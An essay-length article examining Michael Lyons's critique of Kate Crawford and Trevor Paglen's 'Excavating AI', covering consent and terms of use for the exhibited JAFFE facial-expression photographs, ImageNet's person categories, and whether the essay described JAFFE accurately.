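# Michael Lyons's critique of Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen's "Excavating AI"

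## The exhibition, the essay and the case for showing training images

In 2019 Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of artificial intelligence, and the artist Trevor Paglen exhibited photographs of people that computer scientists had used to develop face recognition and related software. They also published an online essay, "Excavating AI", on the politics of such collections. A year later Michael Lyons, a professor at Ritsumeikan University in Japan and co-creator of one of the exhibited collections, accused them of showing women's faces without the women's consent and of giving a false account in their essay of what the photographs were for. An academic journal published a formal correction in November 2021.

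A training set is a collection of labelled examples from which a machine-learning system learns to classify new ones. A label is the word or category someone has given an example, such as "apple" for a picture of an apple. Informed consent is voluntary agreement given in advance by a person who has learned how others will use their data. The dispute centres on JAFFE, the Japanese Female Facial Expression dataset, which Lyons made with his colleagues Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba in the late 1990s. It contains 213 photographs of ten women posing expressions such as happiness and fear, along with observers' ratings of the pictures.

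### The two exhibitions

"Training Humans" ran from 12 September 2019 to 24 February 2020 at the Osservatorio, a Milan gallery run by Fondazione Prada, the fashion house's non-profit arts foundation. The foundation's press release, *Training Humans Symposium* (2019), presents it as the first major photography show about training images. In *Training Humans*, a note on his studio's website, Paglen explains that he and Crawford wanted to take these everyday pictures seriously, both as a kind of vernacular photography and as infrastructure for a growing number of digital platforms.

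The critic Launay describes the rooms most fully, in *Kate Crawford | Trevor Paglen*. The show opened with a 1963 report by Woodrow Bledsoe on the earliest known attempt to make a computer recognise faces. Next came FERET, a US Department of Defense collection of 14,126 pictures of 1,199 people, and then a set of police photographs, supplied by the FBI, of people who had been arrested several times and had since died. Paglen joked that these two government datasets "are to facial recognition what the kilogram is to mass". Celebrity portraits hung near a set of 46,836 selfies that a Florida university laboratory had taken from Instagram without asking permission. JAFFE hung beside the categories of UTKFace, a dataset that sorts faces by age, race and gender. A second review, We Make Money Not Art's *Training Humans. How machines see and judge us*, also lists fingerprints, irises, voice samples,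 recordings of how people walk and the Cohn-Kanade database of facial expressions.

Some of the people shown in the exhibition had sat for researchers, some had been photographed by the police, and some had posted a holiday picture. Paglen nonetheless described the whole display as part of a long tradition of capturing people's images without their consent (quoted in Ruiz, 2019, *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*).

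"Making Faces" was much shorter, running on 19 and 20 January 2020 at Maxim's, a Belle Époque restaurant in Paris, during haute couture week. According to Prada, Crawford and Paglen filled the interior with pages from phrenology textbooks, old mugshots, training images, measuring instruments and patent applications from large technology companies. The occasion was Prada Mode, which the company calls a travelling social club. Prada Group's *Prada Mode Paris* lists a panel on the politics of biometrics, a conversation with students of the École Normale Supérieure, a dinner that Prada hosted with *Vogue Paris* and two nights of parties. The setting matters to the later quarrel because JAFFE's terms of use allow only non-commercial scientific research.

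### The layers of a training set

In *Excavating AI*, dated 19 September 2019, Crawford and Paglen report on two years spent looking at hundreds of image collections. Their method, which they call an archaeology of datasets, is to examine a collection's images, labels and categories for the assumptions of the people who built it.

Crawford and Paglen start from the point that a picture alone does not determine its meaning. Magritte could change what viewers saw in a painted apple by writing that it was not an apple. Someone therefore has to decide what each training image shows, and a training set is a collection of such decisions. Crawford and Paglen find them at three levels: the taxonomy, which is the whole scheme of categories and how they nest; the class, which is a single category; and the individual image with its label. Their thesis is that "every layer of a given training set's architecture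 is infused with politics". They use "politics" broadly, to cover who gets to say what an image means and what happens to people as a result.

Crawford and Paglen's first worked example is JAFFE. They describe its implicit taxonomy as something like the emotions of Japanese women as shown in the face, and object that this already treats emotions as a valid set of visual concepts. The classes are six emotions and a "neutral" state, and they question whether any face is neutral. They also point out that a photograph labelled "angry" shows a woman acting anger in a laboratory. Finally, they state that the dataset was intended to help machines recognise emotions in new pictures. Lyons bases his charge of misdescription largely on that sentence.

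Crawford and Paglen then move from JAFFE to ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures in over 20,000 categories. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford first presented it in 2009, and it became the standard benchmark for object recognition. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s, used search engines to find pictures for each noun, and paid online workers to confirm the matches. About 2,800 of the nouns describe kinds of people. They include "debtor", "snob" and "kleptomaniac", along with racist and sexual slurs, and there are separate categories for assistant and associate professors. One picture labelled "snob" shows a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat.

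The argument is strongest on labels such as "debtor". Nobody can see a debt in a photograph, so a program trained on pictures of "debtors" can only learn to attach the word to something else, such as clothes or posture. More careful workers or a better balance of races and sexes among the debtors would not fix that. Crawford and Paglen extend the point to IBM's "Diversity in Faces", a set of almost a million pictures that the company assembled after critics showed that its software often failed on people with darker skin. IBM's researchers balanced the set by adding more measurements, including facial symmetry and skull shape. To Crawford and Paglen, this looked like a return to nineteenth-century skull measurement, and it did not change the practice of classifying people by their faces.

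Some of the best support comes from ImageNet's makers. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to rate how easily each of 1,239 inoffensive person categories called up a mental image. Only 158 scored 4 or more out of 5. The team then trained a classifier on 143 of the categories. It was right 63.8% of the time on the easily pictured ones and 53.0% on the rest, so the relationship was real but weak. But accuracy reached 89% on "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because the search engines had returned many pictures of old artefacts, some with no person in them. A classifier can evidently score well on a category that doesn't correspond to anything visible in people.

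The claim about every layer of every training set is harder to establish. Crawford and Paglen allow that a category like "apple" may be fairly uncontroversial, and their evidence for the general claim comes from a few datasets they chose, nearly all of them about people. "Debtor" is a bad label for a face whatever its author meant, but whether "angry" is a bad label for a photograph of someone posing anger depends a good deal on what the dataset's makers claimed the label meant.

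### "Missing Persons"

Crawford and Paglen wrote the essay while datasets were being taken offline. In January 2019, about 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet's person categories became inaccessible. Over the following months, Duke University withdrew surveillance footage of its students, Stanford a collection of faces from a café webcam, and Microsoft about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people. The essay discusses these withdrawals in a section titled "Missing Persons", and its response to them may surprise readers, given its criticism of the collections.

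Crawford and Paglen grant that taking an image dataset offline deals with the most obvious violations of privacy. But by then other people have downloaded it many times, and developers have used it to train systems that remain in use in hiring, education, health care and airport security. If one of those systems treats some group badly, investigators can't check which pictures and labels it was trained on once the dataset has been deleted. Deletion also removes part of the history of the field.

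They illustrate the problem with secrecy using a system for detecting violence from drones. Its developers asked 25 volunteers to mimic punching, stabbing, shooting, kicking and strangling, and made 2,000 images of them. In the video the actors stand far apart and exaggerate their movements. The lead researcher planned to test the system over two festivals, yet the full dataset was not public, and the team had published no figures on how often the system mistook harmless behaviour for violence. Without the images, outsiders could not check what the system had been trained to classify as stabbing.

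This is a persuasive argument for preserving training sets, and Crawford and Paglen acted on it by backing up ImageNet before much of it disappeared, according to an endnote. But it doesn't justify public display, because an archive open to vetted researchers would satisfy it. For that they need the further premise, which they state at the end of the essay, that people whom these systems judge deserve a wider discussion than academics can have among themselves. Even that premise leaves open whether the public must see identifiable faces, and Crawford and Paglen themselves redacted the faces in one group of ImageNet pictures in the essay. They leave the question of how future researchers might use such datasets "in ways that don't perpetuate harm" as "a topic for further work".

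### ImageNet Roulette and the 600,000 images

ImageNet Roulette, a program that Paglen's studio trained only on ImageNet's person categories, reached more people than any other part of the project. When a user uploaded a photograph, the program looked for faces, classified each one, and returned the picture with a box around the face and a label. In Milan, it labelled Launay a psycholinguist, a flight attendant and, when she held up her phone, a call girl. It had labelled Paglen a white supremacist. Ruiz reports that white users mostly got absurd job titles, while people of colour reported being labelled with racist slurs.

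Roulette was good evidence of what the person categories contained but weaker evidence about software in use, because Crawford and Paglen had built the classifier as a provocation and, as they acknowledge, researchers typically used ImageNet to recognise objects. Most of that research relied on a subset of 1,000 categories, which included only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players.

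On 17 September 2019, five days after the Milan opening, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove 600,040 images, about half of those in the person categories. Ruiz reported that the team had found 438 categories "unsafe", meaning offensive in any context, and another 1,155 "sensitive", meaning offensive in some contexts. In its paper, the team counts all 1,593 as unsafe. Crawford and Paglen welcomed the decision as a first step, but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper problems. They said that Roulette had achieved its aims, and took it offline on 27 September.

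*The Art Newspaper* ran Ruiz's story under a headline saying that the removal came after the art project had revealed ImageNet's racist bias. The order of events is right, but the team's documents do not support the suggestion that the art project caused the removal. In their announcement, Yang and colleagues date the start of their own project to 1 September 2018, a year before the exhibition, and describe it as "initiated, conceptualized, and executed solely" by themselves. They disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, which explains the disappearance Crawford and Paglen noticed, and submitted their paper for review that August. Neither the announcement nor the paper mentions Roulette, the exhibition or the essay.

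The two groups had some connections, however. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier works that Crawford co-wrote, and Crawford and Paglen thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the ImageNet team, in their acknowledgements. Roulette may also have influenced when the team went public, since the announcement appeared while the paper was still under review, but no document shows whether it did. The artwork clearly made many people care about a problem the team was already working on. The eventual clean-up went further than the first announcement. ImageNet (2021) reported in March of that year that it had removed 2,702 person categories from the full dataset.

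### Lyons's paper

Lyons posted his critique online on 2 September 2020, revised it two days later, and posted a third version on 24 December. All three versions predate the journal correction, so his complaint that Crawford and Paglen had acknowledged no errors refers to the situation in 2020.

Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, calls himself "largely sympathetic" to the project's overall aims and wants democratic control of surveillance technology. He also says he thinks well of Paglen's earlier art. He argues that the way Crawford and Paglen carried out the project undermined its aims.

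Near the start, Lyons discloses that he is a co-author of JAFFE and that in 1995 he managed a team in the face-recognition competition held with FERET, another of the exhibited datasets. He writes that he was uncomfortable working on surveillance and soon left the field. He declares that he has no competing financial interest. He is unusually well informed, because he knows at first hand how JAFFE came about, but he also has a stake in the dispute, because the essay criticises his own work. He is also the main source for the private correspondence, including a letter that the Fondazione Prada sent on 6 August 2020.

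Lyons distinguishes between two kinds of dataset that the Milan exhibition showed side by side. Scraped datasets consist of images collected in bulk from the internet, usually without the knowledge of the people in them. Constructed datasets, such as JAFFE, FERET and Cohn-Kanade, consist of images that researchers made with volunteers under controlled conditions. It is often unclear who agreed to what for a scraped image, but Lyons argues that the terms for the constructed sets are known exactly and that an exhibitor could have read them.

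## Were the women's faces shown without consent?

No document suggests that anyone asked the ten women before their faces went on display in Milan and Paris. Lyons writes that nobody asked him or his colleagues either. The dispute is over whether Crawford and Paglen needed to ask. Lyons argues that they did:

1. The volunteers who posed for JAFFE agreed to let researchers use their pictures for non-commercial scientific research.
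2. The dataset's terms of use pass that limit on to everyone who downloads it.
3. Someone who downloads the pictures cannot widen what the people in them agreed to.
4. An art exhibition is not non-commercial scientific research.
5. Crawford and Paglen therefore needed the women's permission before showing their faces.

Lyons separates this argument from copyright. A Creative Commons licence, or the "fair use" rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission, governs what people may do with a photographer's work. Neither shows that the person photographed consented. By the same reasoning, Lyons and his colleagues could not have approved the exhibition on the women's behalf. He considers the missing consent more serious than the breach of his own terms.

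Lyons also accuses Crawford and Paglen of a double standard. They object in their essay that ImageNet's makers collected people's selfies and holiday photographs without their knowledge, and they count classifying people without consent among the harms. They could answer that they were exposing the practice, whereas ImageNet's makers were building on it. But ImageNet's makers also thought their purpose was worthwhile, and Crawford and Paglen don't accept that as a substitute for consent.

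### What the volunteers had agreed to

Lyons gives his own account of how JAFFE was made in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), his second paper on the dispute. He writes that Kamachi recruited the volunteers in Kyushu University's psychology department in 1996. Each woman faced the camera through a semi-reflective plastic pane, watched her reflection and triggered the shutter herself. According to his first paper, ethics committees oversaw the work behind all three constructed datasets in the show (JAFFE, FERET and Cohn-Kanade) and required informed consent.

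Lyons's distinction between constructed and scraped datasets depends on those agreements, since the laboratory that collected the Instagram selfies had none. The distinction doesn't cover everything exhibited in Milan, because the FBI's photographs of people under arrest came neither from volunteers nor from the internet.

Lyons says that the status of consent is "precisely known" for the constructed sets, but the JAFFE consent forms are not public. He and his colleagues took the photographs for one experiment and, by his account, made them available to other scientists when the project ended in 1998. He says the women had consented to the use of their faces in non-commercial scientific research, which would cover that sharing. Without the forms, outsiders cannot check whether the women knew in 1996 that strangers would later download their pictures. This weakens Lyons's claim to certainty,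 but it does little to help Crawford and Paglen's case, because if the women agreed to less than he says, an art exhibition was even further outside what they had accepted.

There is better independent evidence about consent for Cohn-Kanade, which consists of short image sequences of young adults making facial movements on instruction. In *A Web Survey for Facial Expressions Evaluation*, Sorci, Antonini and colleagues (2008) describe an online study in which members of the public judged expressions from the database. They report that only 11 of the 104 participants had consented to publication, and they took their survey pictures from those 11. It is not known whether the Milan display did the same. Lyons says that all three sets allow limited reproduction in scholarly articles, but for Cohn-Kanade that seems to have depended on who was in the picture.

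Other dataset makers have also specified which people's photographs may be shown. The Max Planck Digital Library distributes a set of portraits called FACES, which was not in the exhibition. Its rules bar users from showing the photographs in any publication, presentation or exhibition, except that researchers may show pictures of six people to illustrate their methods.

### The terms of use

FERET has the strictest terms of the three. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distributes it, and users must first accept the *Color FERET Database Release Agreement*. They may not publish or pass on the database "in any way or form whatsoever, whether for profit or not". Images may appear only in technical documents reporting on face recognition research, with no more than 15 in a publication. Lyons describes FERET as open to non-commercial scientific research, which is looser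 than this wording. Under the agreement, making no money would not justify a public display. The agreement covers the colour version that NIST now offers, so Crawford and Paglen may have obtained their copy under different conditions.

The Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Cohn-Kanade AU-Coded Facial Expression Database* offers the images to "the research community" and directs users to an agreement form.

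JAFFE's current terms, on the Zenodo page *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset* (1997), limit use to non-commercial scientific research and allow at most ten sample images in scientific publications. They forbid posting the images on the web, broadcasting them, or exhibiting them in museums and galleries. The page carries the dataset's original date but cites Lyons's 2021 paper, so this wording is later than both exhibitions. An apparently older page, KASRL's *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Database*, offers the images free for non-commercial research. It doesn't include the word "scientific" or mention exhibitions, but it sends users elsewhere for download instructions, and fuller conditions may have appeared there.

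It would therefore be unfair to fault Crawford and Paglen for ignoring a ban on gallery display that Lyons may have written in response to them. His case has to rest on the terms he says were in force when they downloaded the images, which limited use to non-commercial scientific research and banned redistribution.

### Was the exhibition scientific research?

According to Lyons, the artists and the Fondazione Prada maintained that it was, and that it was non-commercial. He cites the foundation's letter of 6 August 2020 as his source in a footnote but does not reproduce it, so the foundation's reasoning is not on record.

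Lyons's evidence that the exhibitions were commercial is uneven. Visitors to "Training Humans" had to buy a ticket, and the museum bookshop sold a catalogue containing JAFFE images. But non-profit museums often charge for tickets and catalogues, and academic publishers charge for journals too. His suggestion that the shows may have boosted sales of Paglen's photobooks is a guess.

"Making Faces", held at Prada's social club, is much harder to defend. Lyons points to the celebrity guests, the food by a Michelin-starred chef and the visible participation of the Prada Group's chief executive. In the September 2020 version of his paper, Lyons said his remarks about corporate sponsors were general and not directed at Prada, but he removed that sentence from the December version.

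The word "scientific" is a bigger problem for Crawford and Paglen's use of the pictures in Milan. They had spent two years studying image collections, which many humanities scholars would call research, and the critic Launay reports that they did not claim the pictures on display were art. If they accepted the looser terms of the older JAFFE page, those terms probably covered their study of the dataset. But exhibiting the pictures was a separate act. Lyons says the terms allowed researchers to print a few sample faces in an article, which they do to report results to other researchers. Showing the faces to any ticket holder in a gallery served a different purpose, even if the exhibition drew on extensive research. Lyons is right about Paris and, on the most natural reading of the terms, about Milan.

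Italian law may have been more permissive than JAFFE's terms. Article 96 of Law 633 of 1941 forbids displaying, reproducing or commercially distributing a portrait without the sitter's consent, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Italy gay pride photo doesn't infringe portrait rights* (2014) explains. Article 97, which the state police magazine Polizia Moderna quotes, removes the need for consent in several cases, including for scientific, educational or cultural purposes. Even then, nobody may exhibit a portrait in a way that harms the sitter's honour, reputation or dignity.

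Selling tickets does not necessarily rule out the exemption. The law firm Canella Camaiora, in *Using the image of well-known personalities for paid exhibitions and displays*, describes a case in which the court considered an exhibition's purpose rather than its "museum" label and found no specific profit motive. That case concerned famous people, whereas the women in JAFFE were private volunteers. There is no known ruling on the JAFFE images, and Italian law would not settle the question for the Paris event. Even if the Milan show was lawful, it could have gone beyond what the women agreed to.

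### The offer to remove a face

Crawford addressed the ethics of the display in an interview with Gaia Tedone, which Lyons quotes. She said that she and Paglen had taken care to let anyone who saw their own face, or the face of someone they knew, have it removed. She called this "a freedom and a sense of agency that doesn't normally exist".

Lyons replies that informed consent is meaningless unless it is obtained beforehand. He compares the offer to IBM's promise about "Diversity in Faces", a dataset that Crawford and Paglen criticise in their essay. He calls the offer "ethics bluewashing", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for a kind of malpractice in digital ethics.

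Crawford's offer has some value for scraped datasets. Nobody could have traced everyone in the Instagram selfies, so the realistic choices were to show the pictures with a right of removal, hide the faces, or leave the pictures out. But JAFFE has only ten sitters, and Crawford and Paglen's essay names the three researchers behind the dataset. Emailing one of them would have been the obvious first step towards reaching the women. Instead, the offer relied on women photographed in Japan more than twenty years earlier to find out about an exhibition in Milan, or a two-day one in Paris. Taking a picture off the wall also could not recall the copies that visitors had already made.

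### When Lyons objected

In his 2020 paper, Lyons writes that in August of that year he noticed how widely the JAFFE images had spread. Both shows had closed long before, so it was too late for anyone to use the offer of removal. *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist* (2021) gives a fuller account. Lyons first heard of "Training Humans" several weeks after the Milan opening, when a Netflix producer asked him for permission to show the images. In November 2019 he emailed the artists, intending to tell Paglen that the exhibition violated the terms of use. Paglen took nearly two weeks to send a vague reply, and in a further exchange neither he nor Crawford addressed the objection. Lyons decided not to interfere, hoping the exhibition would be an isolated incident. He says he forgot about it until July 2020, when he came across "Making Faces" and, after searching further, found the pictures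 all over social media.

The two accounts are compatible, and the difference between July and August is trivial. But the 2020 paper leaves out the earlier exchange, and knowing about that exchange changes how its remark about being too late reads. In November 2019 the Milan show still had about three months to run, so Lyons could have asked for the faces to be taken down. By his own account, he let the matter drop. Neither paper mentions him telling any of the women at that point.

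The later account is also more damaging to Crawford and Paglen. If it is accurate, one of the dataset's creators objected, and two months later Crawford and Paglen showed the same faces at the Paris event, this time as looping animations. All of this depends on Lyons's description of emails that he does not reproduce.

### Where the pictures went

Crawford and Paglen were most directly responsible for the display of a face on their own website. The "Excavating AI" page used a JAFFE face as its icon, apparently for more than eleven months, so social media sites displayed it automatically whenever someone shared the link. Crawford herself shared the link in a tweet about the lack of consent behind scraped training sets. The icon had changed by 30 August 2020, possibly at Lyons's request.

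Other people did most of the remaining copying, but the exhibitions made it possible. Lyons says that the artists let visitors share smartphone pictures of the JAFFE display and invited journalists and professional photographers to document it. He found the faces on Instagram, Twitter, Facebook, YouTube and Vimeo, in press coverage and on the Fondazione Prada's website. Getty Images, a commercial picture agency, was selling a photograph in which one of the women was clearly recognisable. By then she was a successful professional with a public profile, and Lyons reports that she was "shocked and dismayed" when he told her. Getty withdrew the picture after several days of emails and international telephone calls. Lyons was only partly successful in getting the images removed elsewhere.

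Lyons had denied permission to the production company, Zero Point Zero, but it still showed JAFFE and Cohn-Kanade faces in "Surveillance", an episode of the Netflix documentary series "Connected". Lyons says that Crawford told the presenter, Latif Nasser, in the programme that the research had military origins and funding. He calls that groundless and says she had not answered his request for an explanation. The production company decided to broadcast the faces, but it was filming an exhibition that had already put them on public view.

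The only reaction on record is one woman's distress, which Lyons reported. The other nine may have been just as upset, or indifferent, or unaware of the affair. Lyons's argument about consent doesn't depend on their reactions, since people can be wronged by a use of their picture that they never discover.

JAFFE was hardly secret before 2019 either. For years it was distributed under an honour code, and users only had to read and accept the conditions before downloading it. Lyons wrote in 2020 that this had led to no serious abuse in more than twenty years, and that he had since begun to vet requests. The current terms, however, forbid users to redistribute the dataset on GitHub, Kaggle and several other named sites, which suggests that copies were circulating. The Zenodo page marks the dataset as "Open".

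The makers' loose control does not mean the women consented, but it makes it harder to blame the exhibitions alone for the women's loss of privacy. The exhibitions changed who was likely to see their faces. A face in a research file mostly reaches people who study expressions, but on Instagram or in a picture agency's catalogue it may reach colleagues, relatives and students.

### Showing a dataset in order to criticise it

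The best defence of Crawford and Paglen is that critics sometimes have to show what they are criticising. If a dataset's makers could forbid display through its terms of use, a company could protect a harmful product from scrutiny in the same way. Lyons is not a neutral judge of who should see JAFFE. Part of Crawford and Paglen's point is also visual. Viewers who see a woman acting anger beside the label "angry" can judge for themselves how much the label leaves out, which they could not do if her face were blurred.

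This defence works well against the terms of use but is much weaker against the women's claim to decide for themselves, because they had made no product and had no criticism to suppress. The defence also supports showing only a few pictures, whereas Lyons counts more than a hundred of JAFFE's 213 images in the Milan exhibition. Crawford and Paglen knew how to make their case with less exposure, since they had redacted faces in some of the ImageNet pictures in their essay. They could have asked the ten women through Lyons and his colleagues and shown only those who agreed. If all ten had refused, they could still have shown the difference between a pose and a feeling with a picture of a volunteer acting angry, though that picture would not have been evidence about JAFFE.

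## Did the essay describe the dataset correctly?

JAFFE is the first worked example in "Excavating AI", so mistakes about it weaken the essay where Crawford and Paglen explain their method. In his 2021 paper, Lyons examines their passage on JAFFE almost sentence by sentence and calls nearly all of it false. Readers can check much of what he says, because he and his colleagues described the photographs and the experiment in a 1998 conference paper, two decades before the dispute.

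### Making and rating the pictures

In 1996, ten women at Kyushu University each posed happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust and fear three or four times, and also posed with no expression. The psychologist Paul Ekman and others had proposed that people in every culture recognise these six expressions. According to Lyons, the women received only a Japanese word for each one, with no instructions about which muscles to move and no face to copy. Ekman had built his standard set by repeatedly selecting the most typical photographs, whereas Lyons and his colleagues kept nearly all of theirs. Six of their 219 pictures are missing from the public version, which Lyons attributes to an oversight.

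For *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets* (1998), Lyons, Akamatsu and colleagues then had Japanese women undergraduates score the pictures from one to five on each of the six words. Because the women scored every word instead of choosing one, a picture could score highly for both surprise and fear. Two groups of 31 split the pictures about evenly, so each score is an average over about 31 women, although descriptions of JAFFE usually mention 60 raters. Another 30 women rated a selection with no fear poses, and fear was not one of the words they scored.

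Each picture therefore comes with a list of average scores. One happy pose scored 4.87 for happiness and between 1.13 and 1.32 for everything else. Crawford and Paglen never mention these ratings, which is a serious omission in an account of how the dataset describes faces.

### The experiment

The researchers wanted to know whether a simple model of early vision could predict which expressions people see as similar. They built the model from Gabor filters, which are mathematical functions that look like small patches of stripes fading out at the edges. A Gabor filter responds strongly wherever an image has light and dark bands of matching width and direction, such as a crease beside the mouth. Some cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond in roughly the same way.

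The test had four steps:

1. The researchers placed a grid of 34 points on each face by hand and calculated how strongly 18 filters (three stripe widths in six directions) responded at each point.
2. For two pictures of the same woman, they compared the responses at matching points and averaged the results into one similarity score.
3. They measured how far apart the raters had placed the same two pictures. If the six average scores are a₁ to a₆ for one picture and b₁ to b₆ for the other, the distance is √[(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (a₆ − b₆)²].
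4. They checked how closely the model's ranking of the pairs, from most to least alike, matched the raters' ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

The correlation averaged 0.57 over nine of the women, and 0.68 in the version without fear. A cruder model that used only the positions of the facial points gave correlations of 0.37 and 0.46. The researchers left the tenth woman out of the averages because her expressions were hard to interpret.

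They also plotted the pictures so that similar ones lay close together. The filters and the ratings produced much the same map, with one axis running from pleasant to unpleasant and the other from low to high arousal. This was relevant to an old dispute between psychologists who sort emotions into categories and those who place them along such dimensions. Lyons says the project had two aims, to address that dispute and to test the model.

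The researchers trained no classifier and did not use the pose labels in the comparison. They wrote in 1998 that working with ratings "relaxes the requirement for ground truth in labelling expression categories". Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba say more explicitly in *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets (IVC Special Issue)* (2020) that ratings reduce the difficulty of using Ekman's standard expressions in another culture. Lyons wrote that longer version for a journal issue that never appeared, and posted it in September 2020, just after his first critique. The 1998 wording is therefore better evidence of what the team thought before anyone had criticised the dataset.

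### The intended purpose

The journal later deleted Crawford and Paglen's sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose. They gave no source for it, and it is wrong about why the women posed. Lyons adds that he would have photographed a larger and more diverse group if he had wanted a training set.

Lyons overstates his case, though, when he calls the claim "pure fiction" and the project's aims "non-technological". The 1998 paper opens with the hope of more natural communication between people and computers, and describes automatic recognition of natural facial expressions as "a necessary step towards this goal". According to its abstract, the results show that a classifier using Gabor filters is possible. The team hoped its work would lead to recognition software, even though it had not made the pictures to train any.

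Lyons also helped train the first classifier on JAFFE. By his account, the computer vision researcher Zhengyou Zhang proposed the project after hearing him speak. In *Comparison Between Geometry-Based and Gabor-Wavelets-Based Facial Expression Recognition* (1998), Zhang, Lyons and colleagues trained a neural network on the 213 pictures. They presented the results at the same conference as the Gabor paper and listed "human behavior interpretation" among the uses of such systems. So many other researchers later used JAFFE to benchmark algorithms that Lyons publicly questioned the practice in 2007. He warned that classifying expressions in a benchmark was a different problem from recognising emotion.

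Crawford and Paglen probably inferred JAFFE's purpose from this later use. If they had written that researchers often used JAFFE to train and test expression classifiers, they would have been right, and Lyons would have had much less to object to. They would still have needed to show that those classifiers mattered outside universities, since Lyons says most were academic exercises unfit for practical use.

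### The assumptions

Crawford and Paglen then list several "implicit assertions" in JAFFE. Lyons replies that he and his colleagues asserted none of them. He also objects that an implication needs a premise, and that Crawford and Paglen never supply one. That criticism is fair, but a suitable premise isn't hard to find. Anyone who trains a classifier on the pose labels in JAFFE's file names and treats its output as a reading of what a person feels has to make some of the listed assumptions, even though JAFFE's makers never held them.

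Lyons calls the claim that there are six emotions plus a neutral state nonsensical and denies ever holding it. He points out that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, a critic of Ekman whom Crawford and Paglen cite, has run experiments with five expressions and a neutral face, and nobody concludes that she believes in only five emotions. He is right that using six categories in an experiment doesn't commit a researcher to the view that only six emotions exist. But Zhang's network had seven outputs, one for each pose and one for neutral, and their probabilities had to add up to one. Given a bored or contemptuous face, it would have had to divide all the probability among those seven. That limit is harmless in a test on JAFFE, but it is misleading in a product that people use to judge strangers.

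Lyons responds to the essay's doubt about neutral faces by saying that the idea is not meaningless, but that raters saw some expression in every "expressionless" pose. This shows that the dataset's makers did not assume those faces were blank. It also supports Crawford and Paglen's doubt about the label, since a classifier would learn "neutral" from faces that viewers did not find neutral.

The dataset's makers did not assume that expressions were uniform across the women. They analysed each woman separately, and with fear included, the model's correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, even after they excluded the woman with the puzzling expressions. Lyons also reports that in a later study he co-wrote, a classifier was considerably less accurate on women it had not been trained on. Someone who expected a program trained on ten women to work on everybody would be making the assumption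 that Crawford and Paglen describe.

Crawford and Paglen's most serious claim is that JAFFE assumes a fixed relationship between a woman's face and her "true emotional state". Lyons and his colleagues described the expressions as posed and studied how they looked to other people, so the women did not need to feel anything. The 1998 paper does say that the face displays cues "to emotional state", but a cue can be unreliable. Crawford and Paglen also call the expressions "performed" and unrelated to any inner state. Lyons takes this as a sign that they had not read his documentation, which already made the point. But Crawford and Paglen were criticizing the label, which doesn't mention the acting.

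### The fear pictures

Each file name includes a two-letter code for the expression the researchers had requested, such as "FE" for fear. Lyons compares these codes with the word that raters scored highest:

| Requested pose | Pictures where the same word scored highest | Other words that scored highest |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100% | none |
| Sadness | 97% | disgust 3% |
| Surprise | 97% | happiness 3% |
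| Disgust | 90% | anger 6%, happiness 3% |
| Anger | 80% | disgust 17%, happiness 3% |
| Fear | 25% | surprise 31%, disgust 28%, sadness 16% |

Overall agreement is 81%, or 93% without the fear poses. In 1998, Zhang and colleagues reported lower figures, 79.5% and 85.6%, the second from the separate group of 30 raters who saw no fear pictures. Fear was the main problem in both sets of figures. The percentages in the table are consistent with 32 fear pictures, of which raters saw eight mainly as fear. All 32 are coded "FE".

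None of this surprised the makers. Jiro Gyoba, the perceptual psychologist on the team, had warned that Japanese viewers would not reliably recognise posed fear. Fear ratings also varied more than the others in pilot experiments, and in the longer version of the Gabor paper the team gives this as the reason for running a second version of the experiment that left out fear. They also warned in the README file that comes with the pictures that "the expressions are never pure expressions of one emotion but always admixtures", and that each label records the expression the researchers asked for. They expected a label to fail, measured how often it did and published the result, so they did not believe in a fixed match between faces and emotions.

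The same pictures are also a problem when a classifier is trained on the codes. Zhang's network matched the codes 90.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the raters, but it was no better than people at recognizing fear. It had been trained on labelled examples, including other pictures of the same women, while the raters had no examples. Lyons makes both points and says he vetoed a claim in the joint paper that the network was more accurate than humans. The published conclusion still includes the statement that the network matched the codes more often than people did.

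A program's score on JAFFE measures how well it identifies the expression each woman was asked to pose. Zhang and colleagues' network gave one fear picture a probability of 0.502 for sadness and 0.479 for fear, which counted as a mistake. Yet raters saw sadness as the main expression in about one fear picture in six, so the network's answer may have been closer to what people saw. Zhang and colleagues themselves remarked that the network's answer was usually reasonable in such cases, because the woman might have posed the expression incorrectly.

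Labels can also depend on the viewer's culture. In a later study that Lyons co-wrote, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one anger pose as anger. For one disgust pose, the figures were 66% and 18%. Lyons chose these two pictures as illustrations, so the gap may be smaller for most of the others. A 2026 review, *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, reports that people in East Asian cultures often recognise fear, surprise, anger and disgust less accurately than people in Western ones, although JAFFE's raters had no such difficulty with surprise.

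A developer could avoid some of these problems by training on the ratings, which record mixed emotions and cases where the raters saw something other than the pose. The program would then learn how young Japanese women in the 1990s saw the faces, and the developer could at least describe clearly what it had learnt. Crawford and Paglen could have used the ratings and the README to show what a user loses by reducing a face to one word. That argument would have been stronger than the one they made, and fairer to the dataset's makers.

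### The dispute over Ekman

Crawford and Paglen trace the six categories to Ekman. In an endnote, they quote a report by the AI Now Institute, which published their essay. According to the report, Ekman regarded the face as "a direct window to the soul", and his theories have not survived scrutiny. Lyons replied in his 2020 paper that Ekman had proposed six universally recognised expressions and any number of others that vary by culture. He also cited a survey in which most emotion researchers accepted some of Ekman's main views. Lyons considers Ekman's work contested but not discredited, and thinks Barrett's alternative has not replaced it.

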